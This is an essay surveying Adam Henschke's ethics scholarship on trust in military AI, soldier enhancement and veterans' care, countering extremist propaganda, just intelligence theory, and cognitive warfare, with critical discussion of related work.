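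Henschke also distinguishes whether people trust AI from whether it deserves their trust. He is interested in accounts of trust as an "unquestioning attitude", and wants armies to train soldiers to question AI, much as they have learned to train them in the law of war. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, describes a class exercise that supports this. One group planned without AI, another used it to check for gaps, and a third used it from the start. He concluded that people need their own expertise to recognise when the AI is wrong. But the case for minotaurs rests largely on speed, and a soldier who stops to question an order loses some of the time the machine saved. Questioning is therefore much more realistic for officers planning a campaign than for a squad under fire.

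### The horizon scan

*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) reports a horizon scan, a structured attempt to identify problems early, on the military use of AI to improve human performance. Henschke is one of its 30 authors. The 33 participants, from eight countries, proposed issues, which the organisers reduced to 62 by merging duplicates. Each participant then scored every issue anonymously from 0 to 1,000 for a mixture of plausibility, novelty and impact, without using the same score twice. The organisers standardised the scores so that generous scorers did not have more influence than harsh ones. They also had each leading issue researched by at least two "cynics" who had not proposed it.

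Twenty participants met in Boston in June 2022 to discuss the leading issues and score them again. They settled on 12, which Hereth and colleagues group by whether they will matter most within five years, in five to ten years, or later. The article appeared in December 2025, but these judgements date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. If the five years are counted from the workshop, the first period ends in mid-2027. Almost four-fifths of the original participants came from the humanities and social sciences, and Hereth and colleagues admit that agreement among them may not mean that they are right. Because the group chose the list together, it also does not show which issues Henschke thought most important.

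One near-term issue is the use of AI in military decisions. If a hypersonic missile is approaching an aircraft carrier, waiting for a person to approve the defence could mean losing the ship. That is a reason to take the person out of the decision, but doing so may also remove safeguards that international law presupposes. Participants came to the workshop assuming a human would always take part in the decision. Some relaxed this view for uses such as logistics, where they saw no pressing moral problem.

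Another is training. Hereth and colleagues imagine a system that reports a "59% chance of attack" and ask whether that amounts to a coin toss and whether it justifies lethal force. They give no rule, but they say operators need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability. An operator should therefore find out how the system has performed. If its figures are accurate, an attack follows about 59 of every 100 such warnings, and the 41 without an attack do not show that the system is faulty.

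The right response depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *L* be the harm done by ignoring a real attack, and *F* the harm done by responding to a false alarm. If responding would prevent *L*, it does less expected harm than waiting when 0.59 × *L* is greater than 0.41 × *F*, which means *F* must be less than about 1.4 times *L*. An order to take shelter easily meets this condition, because people would lose only a few minutes if the alarm were false, but firing on an approaching car may not, because it could kill a family. Meeting the condition is also not enough to make firing permissible. Discrimination requires good grounds for thinking that the people in the car are attackers, and a 41% chance that there is no attack leaves a lot of doubt.

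### Enhanced soldiers

Several other issues in the scan concern military enhancement, the use of a drug, device or other intervention to raise a soldier's abilities above the normal range. Henschke has written about this topic repeatedly. *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?* (2020), written with Sahar Latheef, considers enhancements that improve soldiers' thinking and perhaps their moral decisions. Soldiers are vulnerable because they work in a hierarchy that expects obedience. But if a drug made an exhausted soldier less likely to shoot a civilian, refusing it would put other people at risk. Latheef and Henschke conclude that the right to refuse can be weaker in some situations, though not as a general rule, and that armies need safeguards for autonomy and informed consent.

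A formal right to refuse may give soldiers little real choice. Hereth and colleagues note that soldiers may fear losing a promotion or a good posting, or looking disloyal to their unit. They also raise the possibility that an army will offer an intervention to prevent post-traumatic stress and then spend less on treating soldiers who turned it down.

American law further weakens soldiers' ability to refuse. Irfan and Sirvent (2025), in *A Matter of National Security*, point out that the president can waive informed consent for an experimental medical product in a particular military operation. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), courts have also generally barred service members from suing the government over injuries connected with their service. One court applied this rule to a soldier who had been given LSD without his knowledge. Latheef and Henschke's safeguards would therefore be enforceable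 in the United States only if the law changed.

Henschke's work on life after military service began with a 2019 article on the duty of care that armed forces owe to enhanced veterans. His 2025 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics* argues, according to its abstract, that context determines whether an intervention is an enhancement, so the same intervention can enhance a person for war and "disenhance" them for civilian life.

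An implant could make a soldier react to sudden noises before she has worked out what they are. On patrol, it would get her behind a wall before the second shot. At home, she would throw herself to the floor when someone dropped a saucepan and wake at every creak, and her son would learn not to come up behind her. The implant would still work as designed, but she would be worse off because her surroundings had changed.

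A 2026 article in *AJOB Neuroscience* adds the concept of de-enhancement. This seems to mean losing the enhancement itself, as when army doctors switch off a veteran's implant at discharge and she misses an ability she has relied on for ten years. The terms are not settled, since Hereth and colleagues, including Henschke, use "disenhancement" for the compulsory removal or deactivation of an implant. Henschke complained in 2010 that experts use the same words for different concepts, and that complaint applies here too.

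According to the abstract from the University of Twente, Henschke holds that the military owes veterans a special duty of care in both situations because of its part in the original enhancement. The distinction helps to answer an army that might say the implant is working as intended, or that switching it off only returned the veteran to normal. In either case, the army was responsible for putting it in. But an army is also responsible for a gunner deafened by his own artillery, so it is not obvious what makes the duty to enhanced veterans special. The duty also leaves open what the military should do when the implant harms the veteran if it stays on and harms her in another way if it is switched off.

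Expert opinion supports part of Henschke's concern. In *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, Evans, Gross and Shandler (2025) surveyed 149 specialists in mid-2024, most of them academics. Each judged eight randomly generated scenarios that varied in features such as the technology, its purpose, the surgery involved and whether doctors could reverse it. Respondents classed nearly 85% of scenarios with implanted brain-computer interfaces as enhancements, compared with 41% of those with fitness regimes. The features that made an intervention look more like an enhancement generally also made it less acceptable. Evans and colleagues call the most contentious cases "morally precarious" rather than firmly unacceptable.

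Reversibility was an exception. It made little difference to whether respondents called something an enhancement, but they found reversible interventions more acceptable. This suggests they care about lasting effects, as Henschke does. However, his idea of de-enhancement complicates their preference, because reversing an enhancement may leave a veteran worse off. The scenarios did not vary whether the soldier was at war or at home, so the survey does not test his claim about context.

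Irfan and Sirvent do not name Henschke, but they criticise the kind of debate he contributes to for concentrating on soldiers' consent and long-term care. Civilians in war zones do not consent to soldiers' enhancements, and they may suffer most of the harm. A drug that keeps soldiers awake, for example, could allow longer missions and so cause more injuries among people living nearby. Some of Irfan and Sirvent's proposals, including specialist clinics for veterans and a register of side effects outside the chain of command, would put Henschke's duty of care into practice. Their point about civilians means that an army could look after every enhanced veteran properly and still have been wrong to enhance them, though it does not reduce what the army owes those veterans.

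## Intelligence agencies and information conflict, 2021 to 2026

When governments act against terrorism online, most of the people they affect are civilians, many of whom have done nothing wrong. Henschke took up this problem in *Counter-Terrorism, Ethics and Technology* (2021), a collection he edited with Alastair Reed, Scott Robbins and Seumas Miller. He and Reed contributed a chapter on who should regulate extremist content. That year he also edited another volume on counter-terrorism with Miller and Feltes, for which he wrote about free public communication. His 2024 study with Hardy examined a far-right online community.

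### Extremist propaganda

In *Toward an Ethical Framework for Countering Extremist Propaganda Online*, Henschke and Reed (2021) describe five ways to respond to propaganda from groups such as Islamic State. A platform can remove or hide the propaganda, or show adverts linking to rebuttal videos to people who search for it. Governments and charities can publish counter-messages, talk privately with people who hold extreme views, or teach children to judge what they see online.

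Henschke and Reed then propose five things to check: free speech, the moral authority of whoever decides, transparency, privacy and efficacy. Suppose Europol, the European Union's police agency, finds a recruiting video that shows a beheading. Europol tells the platform that the video breaks the platform's own terms of service, but does not remove such videos itself.

Henschke and Reed start from a presumption against removing speech, which being extreme is not enough to overturn. They would allow removal for significant disrespect to individuals, a high chance of significant harm, or a persistent pattern of such posts, though they admit that "significant" is vague. The video probably qualifies because it degrades the victim and may inspire violence, but a news report describing the same killing would not.

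The platform's moral authority depends on what kind of institution it is. If it merely sells a product, fair terms of service may be enough to give it that authority, provided that users meaningfully consented to them. If it is more like a newspaper or a road system, it also has duties to the public. Henschke and Reed leave this question open.

Transparency means that the person who posted the video should be able to find out what was wrong with it and appeal quickly. This matters because software now finds much of the material, and platforms make mistakes. Twitter, for example, once suspended a man for threatening to kill a mosquito. In the first quarter of 2018, Facebook removed or put warnings on 1.9 million pieces of violent extremist content, and it had found 99% of them itself. If only 1% of those decisions were wrong, Facebook made 19,000 mistakes in three months.

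Privacy hardly protects a video that someone has posted publicly, but it does protect a viewer who confides in an online counsellor, unless the counsellor reasonably suspects a serious crime. Finally, removal has to be effective, because if copies reappear within the hour, it has less benefit to justify the interference with speech.

Counter-messages raise a different difficulty, because young people tempted by Islamic State are unlikely to believe a government. A ministry may therefore pay a community group to make the counter-message. The audience may stop listening if the group names its sponsor, but if the group hides the sponsor and a journalist finds out, it may lose their trust for good. Henschke and Reed conclude that a programme that can succeed only through deception needs redesigning. They would also keep counter-messaging away from the police, the army and the intelligence agencies.

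Efficacy is the hardest of the five to establish. Henschke and Reed call it core to any ethical framework, but they report that researchers have no agreed way to measure it. For example, a young man who watches a counter-message and never joins a terrorist group might never have joined one anyway. By Henschke and Reed's standard, many existing programmes therefore still lack a justification.

### Just intelligence theory

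Intelligence agencies cannot give up deception, because it is part of their work. *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions* (Henschke, Miller and colleagues, 2024) sets out moral rules for these agencies in liberal democracies. Henschke wrote the chapters on just intelligence theory (3), privacy (8) and trust (9). He wrote the first and last chapters with Patrick Walsh, and the chapter on disruptive technologies (10) with Walsh and Roger Bradbury. Miller wrote the chapters on the concept of intelligence (2), discrimination, necessity and proportionality (4), and espionage (5). Andrew Alexandra wrote chapters 6 and 7, on covert action and psychological operations.

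Just intelligence theory borrows from just war theory because both deal with acts that are normally wrong. A soldier may kill an enemy soldier, and an intelligence officer may have to lie to his wife about his job. But Henschke argues that the conditions for war do not carry over unchanged. A country enters and leaves a state of war, whereas its intelligence agencies work all the time. A country also needs intelligence to find out whether it has a just cause for war, so it cannot wait for one before collecting intelligence. And nobody can fully weigh the value of information before knowing what it is.

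Henschke calls his adapted conditions *jus ad intelligentiam*, after *jus ad bellum*. They apply to high-level decisions about operations and to the agencies themselves. In the book's running example, a friendly government warns the imaginary country Anxietous that another imaginary country, Belligerence, is trying to buy large amounts of weapons. Anxietous's foreign intelligence agency wants to bug the room where Belligerence's leaders discuss military plans.

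1. Just cause. The purpose must be to help Anxietous make decisions that protect it from a national security threat, or that give it a national security advantage over Belligerence. Learning about a possible invasion qualifies.

2. Right intention. National security must be the ultimate purpose. Anxietous could not plant the bug to get better terms in talks about mining, because that would serve its national interest but not its security.

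3. Legitimate authority. The agency needs a real connection with national security and proper political authorisation, and it must respect basic rights. Henschke's example of a body without this authority is Australia's National Measurement Institute, which wanted citizens' metadata without a warrant to catch supermarkets selling underweight portions of meat.

4. Logical resort. This replaces last resort. As a government becomes more aware of a threat, more operations become permissible. The warning about weapons might justify a look at satellite images, and the bug might become permissible once those images showed troops near the border.

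5. Fitness for purpose. The operation must reliably help the government to decide. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British intelligence relied on a single informant, codenamed Curveball, for claims about mobile weapons factories. Anxietous should therefore check what it hears in the room against other sources.

6. Proportionality. The good must outweigh the bad, including the damage if Belligerence finds the bug. Henschke suggests that the United States may have lost more when its spying on Angela Merkel, the leader of an ally, became public than it would have lost by leaving her alone.

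The just cause condition is much looser than the one in just war theory. A state normally needs to suffer or face an attack before it may go to war, but Belligerence need not have done anything wrong for Anxietous to want an advantage over it. Almost any secret about a rival's army offers some advantage, so the other conditions have to provide most of the restraint.

Walsh and Henschke's final chapter adds the risk of transparency principle. Agencies should act so that public discovery of an act would not undermine the purpose that justified it. That purpose has to be something like protecting a democracy whose citizens can trust its agencies. It cannot simply be the success of the operation, because every bug becomes useless once its targets know about it. Voters in Anxietous would probably accept a bug in Belligerence's war room, but if the agency had also bugged the opposition party at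 home, disclosure would damage the democracy the agency was supposed to protect.

Ford (2025), in *Truth Telling, Trust, and Just Intelligence Theory*, finds most of these adaptations convincing and thinks the transparency principle is correct. Ford is not an outsider, having co-written the earlier paper on trust in cybersecurity with Henschke. But the review also cites some independent support from Amy Zegart's interviews with American intelligence officers, many of whom already imagine how the public would react. One asked, "Would I be proud to tell the American people that we did that?" The question also shows a weakness in the principle, because the officer pictured only Americans, and a public can be proud of an operation that badly wrongs foreigners.

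Ford is less convinced by logical resort. Secret collection is often risky, expensive and slow, so a government should first try cheaper and less harmful ways of learning the same thing. It makes no sense to endanger a human source for something a diplomat would say freely. In that sense, spying can still be a last resort among ways of finding things out. Henschke partly agrees, since he writes that agencies should first use methods that respect rights if these would inform the decision well enough. But his formal principle is only that more operations become permissible as awareness of a threat grows. Ford's objection is therefore a good reason to rewrite the principle so that it requires Anxietous to try diplomacy before burglary.

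Miller, Henschke's co-author, has a more basic doubt. In his chapter 4, he says that just intelligence theory is a useful starting point but may not be workable in the end. Just war theory separates the decision to fight from conduct in the fighting, but intelligence agencies collect information before, during and after wars, and much the same principles of necessity and proportionality apply throughout. If Miller is right, the division that gives *jus ad intelligentiam* its name may not be worth keeping.

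### Privacy, trust and new technology

In chapter 8, Henschke extends his account of privacy to spying between states. If a man peeps at a woman through her window, he wrongs her as one person wrongs another. If the police watch her through her smart television without good reason, they also exceed the powers that citizens have given the state. If the manufacturer watches her, it abuses its customers' acceptance. A foreign spy who does the same has no such relationship with her, and she cannot vote out the spy's government or take her business elsewhere.

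When a foreign power obtained personal data from the Australian National University, Henschke argues, staff and students could do little except hope for better security, and hacking back might have been a crime. The Australian government could confront the other state, and it had a duty to support good defences at home. Henschke calls this kind of breach a problem of international privacy and suggests understanding it as a matter of digital sovereignty.

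This puts the responsibility on the party with the power to act, but it does not settle what states may do to each other. Henschke proposes reciprocity as the principle but does not work out how it would apply. If reciprocity means that a state may do to others what they do to it, the principle could excuse stealing student records in retaliation as easily as it condemns the original theft.

Chapter 9 concerns trust in the agencies. Many officials say that intelligence and politics should be independent of each other. Henschke calls this a myth, though one worth aspiring to. Politicians fund the agencies, often choose their leaders and oversee their work, as they should in a democracy. He argues that what citizens really want from independence is trustworthy agencies, meaning agencies with reliable reports, predictable conduct and motives that fit their purpose.

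A politician who pressures analysts to support a war makes their reports unreliable. A ban on torture makes an agency more predictable, because people know something it will not do even when they cannot watch it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) acted from a bad motive when it bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and mailed him a recording. One agent described the mailing as an attempt to destroy King's marriage.

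Two weeks before the 2016 presidential election, James Comey, then director of the FBI, announced that the bureau had reopened its investigation into Hillary Clinton's use of an email server. Comey feared that speaking would affect the vote and that silence would ruin the FBI's reputation if agents later found a crime. Henschke uses the case to show that politics is not independent of intelligence. The case also shows a limit to his alternative. It is harder to say what trust required here, since a director with accurate information and good motives could have chosen either course.

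In chapter 10, Henschke, Walsh and Bradbury point out that facial recognition endangers spies as well as the people they watch. If an officer joins a foreign nuclear programme under a false name, for example, software may match her face to holiday photographs from before her career began. If her agency deletes the photographs, the gap looks suspicious. If it invents an online past for her, it may need help from social media companies, and it is doubtful that they should help. Even a former classmate's photograph could expose her. Because she cannot solve this alone, the three hold her agency responsible for warning and training her and for checking what is online.

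Encryption can hide criminals or help to catch them. The FBI and the Australian Federal Police ran An0m, a phone service that criminals bought for its secrecy. The FBI paid $180,000 in salary and expenses to a source who built in a master key that let the police read every message.

Open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from publicly available material, is changing the relationship between agencies and the public. Journalists and amateurs can now do some of what only spies used to do. The investigative group Bellingcat, for instance, revealed that Russian troops in Ukraine had switched from encrypted phones to ordinary ones. Their secure system needed phone masts, which the invasion had destroyed. The spread of such skills strengthens the case for the transparency principle, because agencies have less reason to expect their secrets to last.

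The most direct discussion of AI is Miller's, in chapter 4. Agencies apply machine learning to bulk databases that consist mainly of innocent people's data. Defenders say that humans see only the few records the software picks out, and that these records give grounds for reasonable suspicion. Miller replies that the agency still deliberately intrudes on everyone else. He argues that soldiers may never deliberately kill innocent civilians, but that an agency may sometimes override innocent people's privacy, because privacy matters less than life. Henschke had argued in 2020 that what Miller counts as an intrusion need not violate privacy between persons.

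### Cognitive warfare

In *Cognitive Warfare*, Henschke (2025) turns from collecting information to using it. He asks whether liberal democracies may wage cognitive warfare, by which he roughly means deliberately using information, true or false, on civilian populations to affect political and social institutions. During the Second World War, Britain let a corpse with forged papers wash up in Spain so that Germany would defend the wrong coasts. This would not count as cognitive warfare because it targeted military commanders, but a campaign to make German civilians lose faith in their government would.

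The book's seventh chapter, *Grey Matters in Technologies* (2025), follows this kind of conflict from Islamic State's recruiting through the 2016 elections to COVID-19 and scepticism about election results. Its main idea comes from "stochastic terrorism", in which a speaker with a large audience makes violence more likely although nobody can predict which listener will act. After a gunman broadcast his attack on Muslim worshippers in Christchurch in 2019, the FBI arrested a New York man who had shared the video and discussed violence with a cousin. Henschke thinks it is sensible to say that the video influenced the man, though it is hard to prove that it caused his plans.

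Henschke extends the idea to voters. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used Facebook data to build psychological profiles, which are virtual identities in his sense, and tailored political messages to them. One app reportedly collected data on about 310,000 people in Australia, although only 53 people there had used it. In the United States, Russian military hackers took more than 50,000 emails from John Podesta, a senior figure in Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks published many of them. Staff at the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg posed as Americans online and helped to organise real political rallies.

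Henschke does not claim that any of this decided an election. He quotes the political scientist Thomas Rid, who thinks it unlikely that the Internet Research Agency had any discernible effect on how Americans voted. Henschke replies that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust and chaos. He calls this *Zersetzung*, the disintegration of a political community, which a campaign could achieve without changing any votes.

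This reply makes the claim harder to test. "Stochastic influence" explains why nobody can name the voters a campaign swayed, but it is not evidence that the campaign swayed anyone. To get that evidence, researchers would need to compare people who saw the messages with similar people who did not. Henschke offers no such comparison for Cambridge Analytica, and he relies heavily on Christopher Wylie, the whistleblower who believes the company's profiling was decisive in the Brexit referendum.

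A democracy has to decide which such campaigns it may run itself, whether or not they change many votes. Henschke's answer rests on human dignity and political autonomy, which should both guide and constrain what liberal democracies do in cognitive warfare, according to the abstract of the book's ninth chapter, *Foundational Moral and Political Values* (2024). Roughly, a government should treat the people it addresses as more than tools, and should leave a political community able to govern itself. A democracy that broadcasts accurate news under its own name into a censored country seems to meet this standard, since it gives listeners more to reason with. Russians who pose as Americans to organise rallies do not meet it, because they deceive citizens about who is taking part in their politics.

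The Podesta emails are a harder case. They were largely accurate, and they came out alongside evidence that Democratic Party officials had favoured Clinton over Bernie Sanders, which voters had some reason to want to know. But a foreign state had stolen the emails and passed them on to damage one candidate. Political autonomy is a reason to inform voters, but also a reason not to let a foreign government choose what they learn and when.

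Sharma (2026), reviewing the book for the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, praises Henschke for asking whether democracies can fight an information war without becoming what they oppose. Sharma says Henschke gives no easy answers but provides a framework for thinking clearly. An article in Small Wars Journal is more critical. It groups Henschke's framework with others that rely on Kantian ideas of autonomy and dignity, and argues for a more fundamental rethink that begins with how the West understands truth. A firmer commitment to truth would rule out the fake Americans but would not settle what to do about stolen emails that are genuine.
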